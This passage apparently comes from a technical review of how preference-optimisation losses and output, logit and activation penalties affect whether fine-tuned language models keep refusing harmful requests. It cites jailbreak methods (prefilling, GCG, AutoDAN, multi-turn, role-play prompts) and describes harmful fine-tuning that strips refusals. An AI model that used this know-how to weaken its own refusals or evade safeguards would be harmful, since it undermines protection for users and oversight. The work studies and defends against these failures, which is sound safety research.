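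They also ran all three kinds of experiment with IPO, the only other loss they trained with, which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever wider one. In the single-token test, IPO lowered the probability of "No" from 0.88 to 0.01 in OLMo-1B, where "Yes" was again among the tokens that gained probability, but only from 0.62 to 0.59 in Gemma-2B. CHES scores predicted displacement under IPO too.

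### When the chosen response falls

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive a condition that covers responses of any length. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. To first order, a DPO step on a single pair makes the chosen response less probable when

$$\langle g_w, g_l \rangle > \|g_w\|^2.$$

The left side is large when weight changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. Pushing down the probability of the rejected response then lowers that of the chosen response by more than the direct push raises it. In a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the probability of the chosen responses rose slowly and then fell, as in the three-response example.

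An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the chosen response's probability can fall only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$. Jian and colleagues therefore add a penalty of $\max(0, \|g_l\| - \|g_w\|)$ to the DPO loss and combine it with supervised fine-tuning, a method they call Stable Preference Optimization. The method improved results on reasoning and summarisation, but they did not test its effect on refusals.

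They also argue that when the chosen response falls in probability, most of the lost probability goes to whichever response the model already finds most probable. Their experiment, which trained the model to prefer correct answers to "11 × 12" over incorrect ones, does not test this directly, because the chosen answers gained probability along with the most probable response. In Razin and colleagues' theory, the gains also depend on how the model represents responses internally. In the three-response example, the answer starts as the least probable response but gains the most.

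### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland introduced the idea that probability moves to the model's most probable response in earlier work, and called it the squeezing effect. When gradient descent lowers one token's log-probability, it reduces that token's logit, the score that the model converts to a probability. The other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them gains the most.

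Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and training penalises only the third. With a step size of 1, the logits change by +0.70, +0.25 and −0.95, and the probabilities become 80.6%, 18.3% and 1.1%. The second token loses more than a quarter of its probability, although training did not penalise it.

The third token already had a low probability, but training still pushed its logit down almost as hard as possible. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the squeezing effect in vision-language models to such "easy negatives", rejected responses that already have a low probability under the model.

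If the second token is the chosen response, DPO also pushes it up. With an equal step, this changes the logits by −0.70, +0.75 and −0.05. The total changes are 0, +1 and −1, and the chosen token rises from 25% to 48.6%. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the chosen token cannot become less probable when training uses one pair of single-token responses and changes only the output weights. Squeezing alone therefore does not explain likelihood displacement, which in this setting also requires changes in the hidden embeddings.

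Squeezing also doesn't fully explain lost refusals. When a model already refuses a prompt, its most likely response is usually a refusal, so squeezing should mostly increase the probability of that refusal. The danger is greater on prompts where the model's most likely response is a harmful answer.

Luo and colleagues nevertheless treat squeezing and displacement as the same thing, and propose sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) as a remedy. SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. Their version, logits-SAM, moves only the output layer in the first step, which adds just 2–3% to training time.

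Their analysis follows the errors in the model's token probabilities. Pushing a rejected token down makes these errors grow, and they grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. For a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the error by about

$$1 + c\,(\lambda - \rho\lambda^2),$$

where $c$ depends on the learning rate and $\rho > 0$ on how far SAM moves the weights. Without SAM, $\rho$ is zero. The correction grows with the square of the curvature, so it slows the fastest growth most. This analysis keeps the hidden embeddings fixed, so it explains how SAM limits squeezing but not why chosen responses fall. In practice, logits-SAM did make chosen responses more probable when Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B.

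They also measured refusals, using Gemma-2B-IT and the same kind of SORRY-Bench data as Razin and colleagues. In the filtered runs, they used CHES scores to choose which half of the pairs to remove.

| Gemma-2B-IT | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
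| DPO on filtered pairs with logits-SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The test percentages are consistent with a set of 65 prompts, with 47 refusals before training, 46 after DPO and 49 with logits-SAM. These differences are too small to show that logits-SAM alone helps on new prompts. The evidence is stronger for logits-SAM combined with filtering, which gave 57 refusals. The comparison includes no harmless prompts, so some of the gain could be over-refusal. Luo and colleagues also combined logits-SAM with two other preference losses, but not with SimPO, and tested those models only on general response quality.

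### Suppressing harmful answers without strengthening refusals

Pairs that rank a refusal above a harmful answer avoid the worst of this problem, but DPO may still do little to strengthen the refusal. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO mainly suppresses the harmful answer. Once the gap between the two answers is wide enough, the loss weight shrinks and DPO does almost nothing more to reinforce the refusal. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value they used, a fall of 10 in the harmful answer's log-probability cuts the weight from 0.5 to 0.007, even if the refusal has become no more likely.

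A refusal with a log-probability of −6 can gain at most 6, because log-probabilities cannot exceed 0, but a harmful answer's log-probability can fall without limit. A very wide gap between the two must therefore come mostly from making the harmful answer less likely. This imbalance is not built into each training step, since the DPO gradient gives the two responses coefficients of equal size.

Their alternative, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), separates the two goals:

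$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{h,<k}) - \tfrac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(y_h)\big)\Big].$$

The first term trains the model to produce the refusal $y_s$ even after the opening tokens of a harmful answer $y_h$. The strength of this training does not depend on how improbable the harmful answer has become. The second term makes the harmful answer less probable than it was under the reference model, and its gradient shrinks as that probability falls.

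A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to refusal tokens that are more probable under a safety-trained model than under the reference model. In the experiments, a token that is ten times as probable gets a weight of about 1.6.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on refusals and harmful answers, plus ordinary instruction data to preserve general abilities. The table gives attack success rates for Llama. A prefilling attack starts the model's response with harmful text, GCG adds an optimised string to the prompt, and AutoDAN searches for readable jailbreak prompts. The multi-turn attack builds up to the harmful request over several messages. The supervised baseline was also trained on refusals that follow a harmful opening.

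| Llama-3-8B | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

DPO made the model safer against three of the four attacks and no worse against the fourth, so this is not a case of lost refusals. The evidence for the argument about suppression is that, after a harmful opening, DPO left the refusal tokens less probable than they were in the original model. Prefilling attacks still succeeded less often, presumably because the harmful tokens had become less probable too.

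Most of DOOR's advantage over DPO on prefilling attacks comes from supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that imitating refusals matters more there than suppressing harmful answers. On GCG and AutoDAN, combining the two worked clearly better than either alone. DPO also damaged Gemma's general ability more than DOOR did. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 53.6% to 47.8% with DPO and to 50.4% with DOOR.

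### Whether SimPO has the same weakness

Afanasyev and Iov (2026) argue in *SLIME* that SimPO is also vulnerable to displacement, but they tested their own alternative on chat benchmarks, not on refusals.

For a single pair, the formula allows a closer comparison with DPO. SimPO divides each response's gradient by its length, which changes the condition from Jian and colleagues to

$$\langle g_w, g_l \rangle > \frac{|y_l|}{|y_w|}\,\|g_w\|^2.$$

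If the two responses are equally long, this condition is the same as DPO's. The SimPO update then has the same direction as the DPO update and differs only in size, so the three-response example applies to SimPO unchanged. Two refusals of similar length should therefore be as risky for SimPO as for DPO.

SimPO would not necessarily stop sooner either. At the settings used earlier, its loss weight falls to 0.1 when the lead reaches 1.6 per token, or 32 in total for two 20-token refusals. DPO's loss weight falls to 0.1 once the gap has widened by 22.

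With SimPO, unequal response lengths can protect a refusal or make it easier to lose. If the chosen response is a 20-token refusal and the rejected one is a 200-token harmful answer, the refusal's probability falls only when the inner product exceeds ten times $\|g_w\|^2$, so SimPO protects the refusal better than DPO does. If the chosen response is a 60-token refusal with an explanation and the rejected one is a short 15-token refusal, the inner product only has to exceed a quarter of $\|g_w\|^2$. Preference data that reward fuller refusals over short ones could therefore be especially risky with SimPO. Razin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, showing theoretically that giving the chosen response more weight than the rejected one counteracts displacement.

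Experiments have tested only part of this argument. Xiao and colleagues saw the probability of chosen responses fall with SimPO, but they used general preference data. Suresh and colleagues paired refusals with attempted answers, which is the safer kind of pair. Razin and colleagues cover SimPO only in theory, and no published experiment seems to have measured refusals after SimPO training on pairs of two refusals. Repeating Razin and colleagues' experiment with SimPO, using pairs of refusals of equal and unequal length, would test the prediction directly.

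## Penalties on the model's outputs

An output penalty raises the training loss when the model's token probabilities move away from chosen values, usually those of the model before training. SimPO does not compare the model with its original version, so adding such a penalty is an obvious way to try to protect refusals. No published study seems to have added a regulariser of any kind to SimPO and counted refusals. Meng and colleagues suggested combining SimPO with a supervised loss, but their aim was to improve reasoning. The evidence on output penalties therefore comes from other kinds of training, mostly supervised fine-tuning.

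### KL penalties and where they apply

To add a KL penalty to SimPO, one could choose a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$ and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, but the choice of prompts matters at least as much. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only harmless prompts, the model could stop refusing harmful requests without increasing the penalty. The penalty might still help indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for all prompts and limiting changes to its outputs on some prompts can limit changes on others, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

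*HARC* (2026), a method for making refusals harder to bypass, applies a KL penalty only on harmless prompts, to preserve general ability. It uses separate terms for refusals, one of which trains the model directly to refuse harmful prompts. The KL penalty has the largest weight of all the terms because the developers consider general ability the easiest thing to damage in fine-tuning.

The order of the two models in the KL divergence also matters. Suppose again that only a refusal and an answer are possible, and that training lowers the probability of refusing from 99.9% to 50%. The divergence is 2.76 with the trained model first, as in the formula above, and 0.69 with the original model first, as in HARC. The first version heavily penalises giving probability to an answer that the original model almost never gave, so it should protect very confident refusals better.

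In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested a KL penalty on examples of the behaviour it should preserve. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which also makes a model give bad answers to unrelated questions. They tried to confine the damage to medicine with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses, which they either mixed into the training data or used as the text for a KL penalty. A model judge scored answers from 0 to 100, and answers below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored below 80.

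Mixing in the examples made the answers to general questions slightly worse. Giving the examples more weight improved those answers, but the model learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty gave a better trade-off than either, and only DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned responses did about as well.

In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. Some prompts asked it to confirm the user's answer, which was always correct. The model became better at maths but also more likely to agree with wrong answers. To prevent this, they used examples in which the assistant corrects false claims about capital cities. The KL penalty again looked promising. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each update along the gradient of the protective examples, had the best trade-off, although the results varied widely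 across six seeds.

Neither experiment measured refusals. Protective examples worked mainly on similar material, and only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers to greatest common divisor problems. If the same holds for refusals, a KL penalty on plain harmful requests might do little to preserve refusals of harmful requests that come with an instruction about length or format, the kind OLMo 2 stopped refusing after DPO.

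The gap between KL and mixing is surprising, as one commenter on the post observed, because the two can amount to the same thing. If the example responses are samples from the original model, the expected loss from imitating them is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) + H(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term is the entropy of the original model's responses, a measure of how varied they are. Training cannot change it, so imitating enough samples is equivalent to a KL penalty with the original model as the first argument. The equivalence fails if the responses come from another source, because imitation then teaches the model a new style. With only one response per prompt, the model can also memorise the wording. The KL penalty provides much more information per example because it uses the original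 model's probabilities for all possible next tokens.

### Likelihood terms on the chosen response

A likelihood term rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability, whatever happens to the rejected one. Added to SimPO with weight $\alpha$, it gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

This version needs no reference model. It also counters likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of chosen responses described earlier. With the extra term, a step on a single pair makes the chosen response less probable only if

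$$\langle g_w, g_l \rangle > \frac{|y_l|}{|y_w|}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta\,\sigma(-u)}\right)\|g_w\|^2,$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are again the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities and $\sigma(-u)$ is SimPO's loss weight. Without the likelihood term, the factor in large brackets is 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, it is 2 when the loss weight is 0.5 and 6 when the weight has fallen to 0.1, so the protection grows as the model learns the pair. With $\beta = 10$, the corresponding values are only 1.2 and 2. A developer who raises $\beta$ would have to raise $\alpha$ as well to keep the same protection.

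The imitation term helps preserve refusals when they are the chosen responses. Razin and colleagues found that adding one to DPO prevented the loss of refusals on their refusal data. On helpfulness data the chosen response is usually an answer, so the term amounts to supervised fine-tuning on answers, which can itself weaken refusals. The problem is worse when the rejected response is a correct refusal. In the earlier invented pair, a 200-token answer is chosen over a 20-token refusal. Setting $\alpha = 1$ raises the push on each answer token from 0.0088 to 0.0138 and leaves the push against the refusal unchanged, so the regulariser would speed up the loss of refusals.

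ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) has a likelihood term built in. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ applies to the chosen response and $p(y)$ is the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token. The likelihood term may be why ORPO raised refusals far more than SimPO did in the experiment by Suresh and colleagues.

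*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* examines a different kind of term, which maintains the total length-normalised probability of the chosen and rejected responses. This should keep probability from shifting to responses outside the pair, which is the problem with training on two refusals. It would not prevent a loss of refusals when the chosen response is an answer and the rejected one is a refusal, because probability can move from the refusal to the answer without changing the total.

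### A comparison of six training objectives

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared ORPO and KL-regularised fine-tuning with four other objectives. They fine-tuned five chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The training data covered school maths (GSM8K), engineering, legal reasoning and cybersecurity, and ranged from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. They then tried five jailbreaks on each model, such as asking it to play a character without rules or to begin its response with "Sure, I am happy to help!"

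Two of the objectives are new here. Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token, such as "safe", in front of each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts (half of them in this study), in the hope that the model will associate the behaviour with the request. The table gives the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the jailbreaks and the amounts of training.

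| Objective | School maths | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that ORPO and KL regularisation substantially limit the growth of vulnerability as training continues, and that supervised fine-tuning and DPO do worst. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the table. On school maths, the KL-regularised models have the highest average and supervised fine-tuning has the second lowest, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. On the other three datasets, the differences between objectives are smaller than the margins of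 error.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also report that the six objectives hardly differed after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, which suggests that the KL-regularised models did not start out more vulnerable. If they had, an average over different amounts of training could hide slow growth in their vulnerability. But if all six started at about the same level and vulnerability grew fastest under supervised fine-tuning, the average for supervised fine-tuning should be among the highest.

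The KL penalty in this experiment was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. At that strength, lowering a refusal's probability from 90% to 50% would incur a penalty of only about 0.0005, even if the penalty applied to that prompt. The data were task prompts such as maths problems, so the penalty probably covered no refusals. The printed formula subtracts the KL term from the loss, which would reward the model for moving away from the reference. This is presumably a misprint, though a sign error in the code would also explain the result on school maths. However, the KL-regularised models showed no significant increase in agreement with narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic statements, while supervised fine-tuning increased it most. This makes a misprint more likely than a code error, and suggests that the penalty restrained some changes in behaviour without making the models harder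 to jailbreak.

The evidence for ORPO is stronger, at least on school maths. After 800,000 tokens, ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and a maths accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% for inoculation prompting. Because ORPO's accuracy was 13.5 points lower, part of its low attack success rate may reflect the model having learned less.

The data were not matched in every respect either. For DPO and ORPO, the rejected responses included unsafe ones, which gave these two objectives a safety lesson that the others lacked. That alone does not explain ORPO's result, since DPO had the same lesson and did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning. However, the DPO formula in the paper has no reference model:

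$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big).$$

If the code follows this formula, the experiment tested something closer to SimPO instead of DPO, but without SimPO's length normalisation and target margin. The comparison with ORPO would then be only weak evidence that adding a likelihood term makes a loss without a reference model safer when the chosen responses are safe.

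### Penalties on refusal openings

A KL penalty spreads its effect over the whole vocabulary and every position in a response. Refusals depend heavily on a few opening tokens, so several methods concentrate the penalty there. In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed one of the first, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. It replaces the ordinary supervised loss with

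$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\big(\beta_t\,\Delta_t\big),$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the log-probability of the target's token $t$ under the model in training minus its log-probability under the original aligned model. At the start of training, every token has the same weight as in ordinary fine-tuning. The weight shrinks as a token becomes more probable than it was under the original aligned model, and it shrinks faster when $\beta_t$ is large. If training makes a token ten times as probable, its weight falls to 2% of its initial value with $\beta_t = 2$, but only to 89% with $\beta_t = 0.1$. Using large values for the first few tokens and small ones afterwards keeps the openings of responses close to the aligned model's and lets the rest change. They called this a constraint, but in this report's terminology it is a penalty, because the weight never reaches zero.

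*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a KL penalty only to a small set of safety-related tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, this gave a lower attack success rate on every dataset tested than a KL penalty over the full vocabulary. The penalty made the model fit harmful responses in the training data less closely, but had little effect on how well it learned the useful task.

Some methods need even fewer tokens. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, chose the words "I", "cannot" and "can't" because aligned models often use them in refusals. Their method, safety token regularisation, penalises changes in the logits of these tokens:

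$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\ell^{\text{ref}}_{t,k} - \ell_{t,k}\big)^2,$$

where $\ell_{t,k}$ is the logit of safety token $k$ at position $t$. They fine-tuned Llama chat models with LoRA, either on the harmless Alpaca instructions or on 100 harmful examples, and used a safety classifier to count harmful responses. For Alpaca, the table shows the runs with the larger added matrices.

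| Model and training data | Before training | No penalty | Penalty on "I" | Penalty on "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.0% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 1.4% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, harmful examples | 0.0% | 62.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, harmful examples | 12.7% | 47.3% | 13.5% | 7.7% |

These are large effects for a penalty on a single word. They also qualify the point about harmless prompts. Bach and Tran computed the penalty on the fine-tuning data, so on Alpaca it covered almost no refusals, yet the models still gave far fewer harmful responses than models trained without it. Evidently, protection on one kind of prompt can carry over to another.

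The penalty may not need to target refusal words. Bach and Tran found that penalising changes in randomly chosen tokens also made the fine-tuned model safer, and they are unsure why. The penalty may work largely by limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model in general. If so, the model still learned the task almost as well. With penalties on "I" or "cannot", the loss on held-out task data rose from 0.79 to at most 0.81, while the attack success rate fell from 16.7% to between 0.6% and 3.1%. Bach and Tran did not test for over-refusal, so some of the safety gain could come from refusing more harmless requests.

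A logit penalty, unlike a KL penalty, can also stay at zero while the probability of the token it covers falls. Suppose "I" has a logit of 5 and "Sure" has a logit of 0, so that "I" has a probability of 99.3% if these are the only options. If training raises the logit of "Sure" to 7, the probability of "I" drops to 11.9%, but the penalty is still zero because the logit of "I" has not changed. This does not seem to have happened in the experiments. SimPO might be more likely to cause it when the chosen response opens with "Sure", because it pushes that token up directly.

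Penalising refusal probabilities closes this gap. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) does so for steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when someone adds them to its activations. For a set $R$ of tokens that indicate refusal, it takes only their share of the KL divergence:

$$D_R(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v \in R} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p$ comes from the original model and $q$ from the steered one. For a single refusal token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, this is 0.53. If the probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, it is −0.09, so the term slightly rewards the model for refusing harmful prompts more than before. A second term penalises any increase in refusal probability on harmless prompts. The same pair of terms could be added to SimPO, but it would need a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and it would still cover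 only the tokens on the list.

### Refusals that start well and then fail

Protecting the opening of a response does not guarantee a refusal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful coding examples. They then looked at 32 harmful requests for which the model still gave refusal openings at least 90% probability. On 22 of them, the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content.

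Their method, SafeHold, therefore adds two terms to supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{0.6}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i \,\|\, q_i\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}.$$

The first addition is a KL penalty on eight fixed harmful prompts from AdvBench. It compares the current model's probabilities, $p_i$, with the original model's, $q_i$, for only the first token of the response. The second addition is supervised training on refusals rather than a penalty on change. It trains the model to produce a complete, prewritten refusal to the same eight prompts.

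Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then measured how often the models helped with requests for malicious code. Each figure below is an average over the five models and three benchmarks.

| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original models) | 52.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 95.1% |
| With the first-token KL penalty | 71.9% |
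| With the KL penalty and training on the first refusal token | 61.7% |
| With training on the full refusal | 43.3% |
| With the KL penalty and training on the full refusal (SafeHold) | 23.1% |

The KL penalty alone undid about half the damage, and training on full refusals undid considerably more. Combining them worked much better than either alone, so the penalty contributed something that refusal training did not. With full refusals, the models became safer than they were before fine-tuning, which a penalty for moving away from the original model would not be expected to achieve.

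Strengthening the KL penalty did not reliably make it more effective. With only this penalty, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 76.7% at the default weight of 0.6 and 47.2% at 1.5, but 92.4% at 3.0. Tian and colleagues say stronger penalties have limited benefit because they mostly affect the first token. That explains why the penalty does not protect the model fully, but not why doubling the weight from 1.5 to 3.0 raised the attack success rate so much. All the ablation runs used a single seed and a high learning rate, so run-to-run variation could account for part of the increase.

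The headline figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the default weight for the refusal term also gave the lowest average attack success rate on these benchmarks in all five models. SafeHold models refused 2.7% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 4.3% for the original models, so over-refusal does not explain the figure. Fine-tuning without protection raised the refusal rate on these prompts to 59%. This is strange because the same models helped with almost every request for malicious code, and Tian and colleagues do not explain it.

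SafeHold has to counteract training targets that comply with harmful requests, which is a harder test than most helpfulness data would pose. But supervised fine-tuning never directly lowers the probability of a particular refusal, whereas SimPO does so whenever a refusal is the rejected response. It is an open question whether eight prompts would be enough to counter that.

### The dispute over reference models

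Adding a KL penalty to SimPO would restore the reference model that its creators removed. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) argue in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that a reference model is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prevent over-optimisation in offline training, which uses a fixed dataset. Over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps improving on its training objective while its responses get worse by an independent measure.

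Their argument begins with what SimPO implicitly optimises. DPO comes from a reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün replace that penalty with a bonus for entropy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The best model for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$. Solving for the reward gives $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, as it does in DPO, which leaves the loss

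$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

Dividing by length and subtracting a target margin turns this into SimPO. Çağatan and Akgün stress that both changes are practical fixes and do not follow from the derivation.

An entropy bonus is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty on divergence from a uniform distribution, which gives every response the same probability. SimPO's derivation therefore anchors the model to a distribution with no tendency to refuse, whereas DPO's anchors it to its aligned starting point. This gives little theoretical reason to expect SimPO to preserve refusals.

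The entropy bonus also did badly in online training, where the model learns from its own new responses. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all three over-optimised with the entropy bonus, while training with a KL penalty was stable. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at a learning rate 20 times lower. The 1-billion-parameter model did well at $10^{-7}$, but it did about as well with no bonus. Çağatan and Akgün argue that the KL penalty was more stable because it grows as the model drifts and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus rewards the model more as its responses become less probable. Each configuration had only one run, so the comparison between model sizes is uncertain.

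Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works offline because the reference model in DPO mostly supplies a margin for each pair, and SimPO's fixed margin can replace it. When they trained a Pythia model with DPO, the reference model's log-probability gap between chosen and rejected summaries, averaged over each batch, stayed within a fairly narrow range. They conclude that stability depends jointly on the learning rate, the margin and the model's size.

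Some evidence also suggests that SimPO can stay close to its starting point without a reference model. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that SimPO changed models' expressed stances less than DPO did. It attributes this to SimPO's target margin, arguing that the training signal fades quickly once a pair reaches that margin. This explanation is doubtful, since SimPO's loss weight is still one half at the target margin.

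A reference model is not sufficient to preserve refusals either, as the DPO runs by Bhalla and colleagues showed. Those models lost refusals while becoming more accurate, so they had not over-optimised in the usual sense. Showing that a method avoids over-optimisation without a reference model is therefore poor evidence that it would preserve refusals.

Whether a reference model is necessary is much less clear. Two summaries of the same post are about equally probable initially, so a fixed margin may replace the reference model's margin without much loss. An aligned model, however, assigns very different probabilities to a refusal and a harmful answer. In the invented pair, the answer starts with a total log-probability of −160 and the refusal with −6, so the reference model's gap is −154. This gives DPO a margin of −15.4 at $\beta = 0.1$, while SimPO uses the same positive margin as for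 any other pair. A batch average would also hide a few such pairs among many ordinary ones.

*Value Drifts* reports that DPO moved a model only partway towards a stance that the training data preferred but the starting model rarely took, and attributes this to the reference model. The reference model may limit the loss of refusals in the same way, since data that reject a refusal to a harmful prompt also prefer a response the aligned model rarely gives. But results for stances on contested questions may not carry over to refusals, and Bhalla and colleagues show that even a partial shift can be large enough to matter.

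Comparing SimPO with length-normalised DPO would be a cleaner test and would come close to isolating what the reference model contributes. Both losses divide log-probabilities by length, but only length-normalised DPO measures the two responses relative to the reference model. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) compares SimPO, length-normalised DPO and ordinary DPO. The test would train models with each of the first two losses on data that contain rejected refusals, then compare how many refusals the models retain at the same gain in helpfulness.

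## Penalties and constraints on activations and weights

An output penalty protects refusals on the prompts it covers and possibly on similar ones. Developers can instead find the part of the model that produces refusals and penalise or prevent changes to it. If the model uses the same internal structure to refuse all harmful prompts, protecting that structure should also preserve refusals on prompts the developers did not include. This can fail if they pick the wrong structure or protect only part of it. Most of the evidence again comes from supervised fine-tuning.

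### Anchoring the refusal direction

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, measured how far the refusal direction moves during ordinary fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train three chat models on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca instructions, and recomputed the direction at every layer throughout training. The direction turned steadily away from the original, fastest in the first of ten passes over the data. In all three models, it turned strongly in the layers nearest the output.

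Their method, ProCon (short for projection constraint), is a penalty in spite of its name. Before training, one computes the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}_l$ at each layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and records how far every response token in the training data lies along it. The loss then charges for any change in these positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l}\sum_{t} \big|\mathbf{r}_l^\top \mathbf{h}_{l,t} - \mathbf{r}_l^\top \mathbf{h}^{0}_{l,t}\big|\Big],$$

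where $\mathbf{h}_{l,t}$ is the activation at token $t$ and $\mathbf{h}^0_{l,t}$ is its value in the original model. Activations can still move freely at right angles to $\mathbf{r}_l$. The preparation takes one pass of the data through the original model and one stored number per token and layer.

A strong penalty ($\alpha$ of 1 or 2) throughout training preserved more refusals than a light one (0.1 or 0.2), but the models learned less of the task. Du and colleagues therefore also tried a warm-up of a few passes with a strong penalty, followed by the usual ten passes with no penalty. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak.

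| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty in warm-up only | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Warm-up plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

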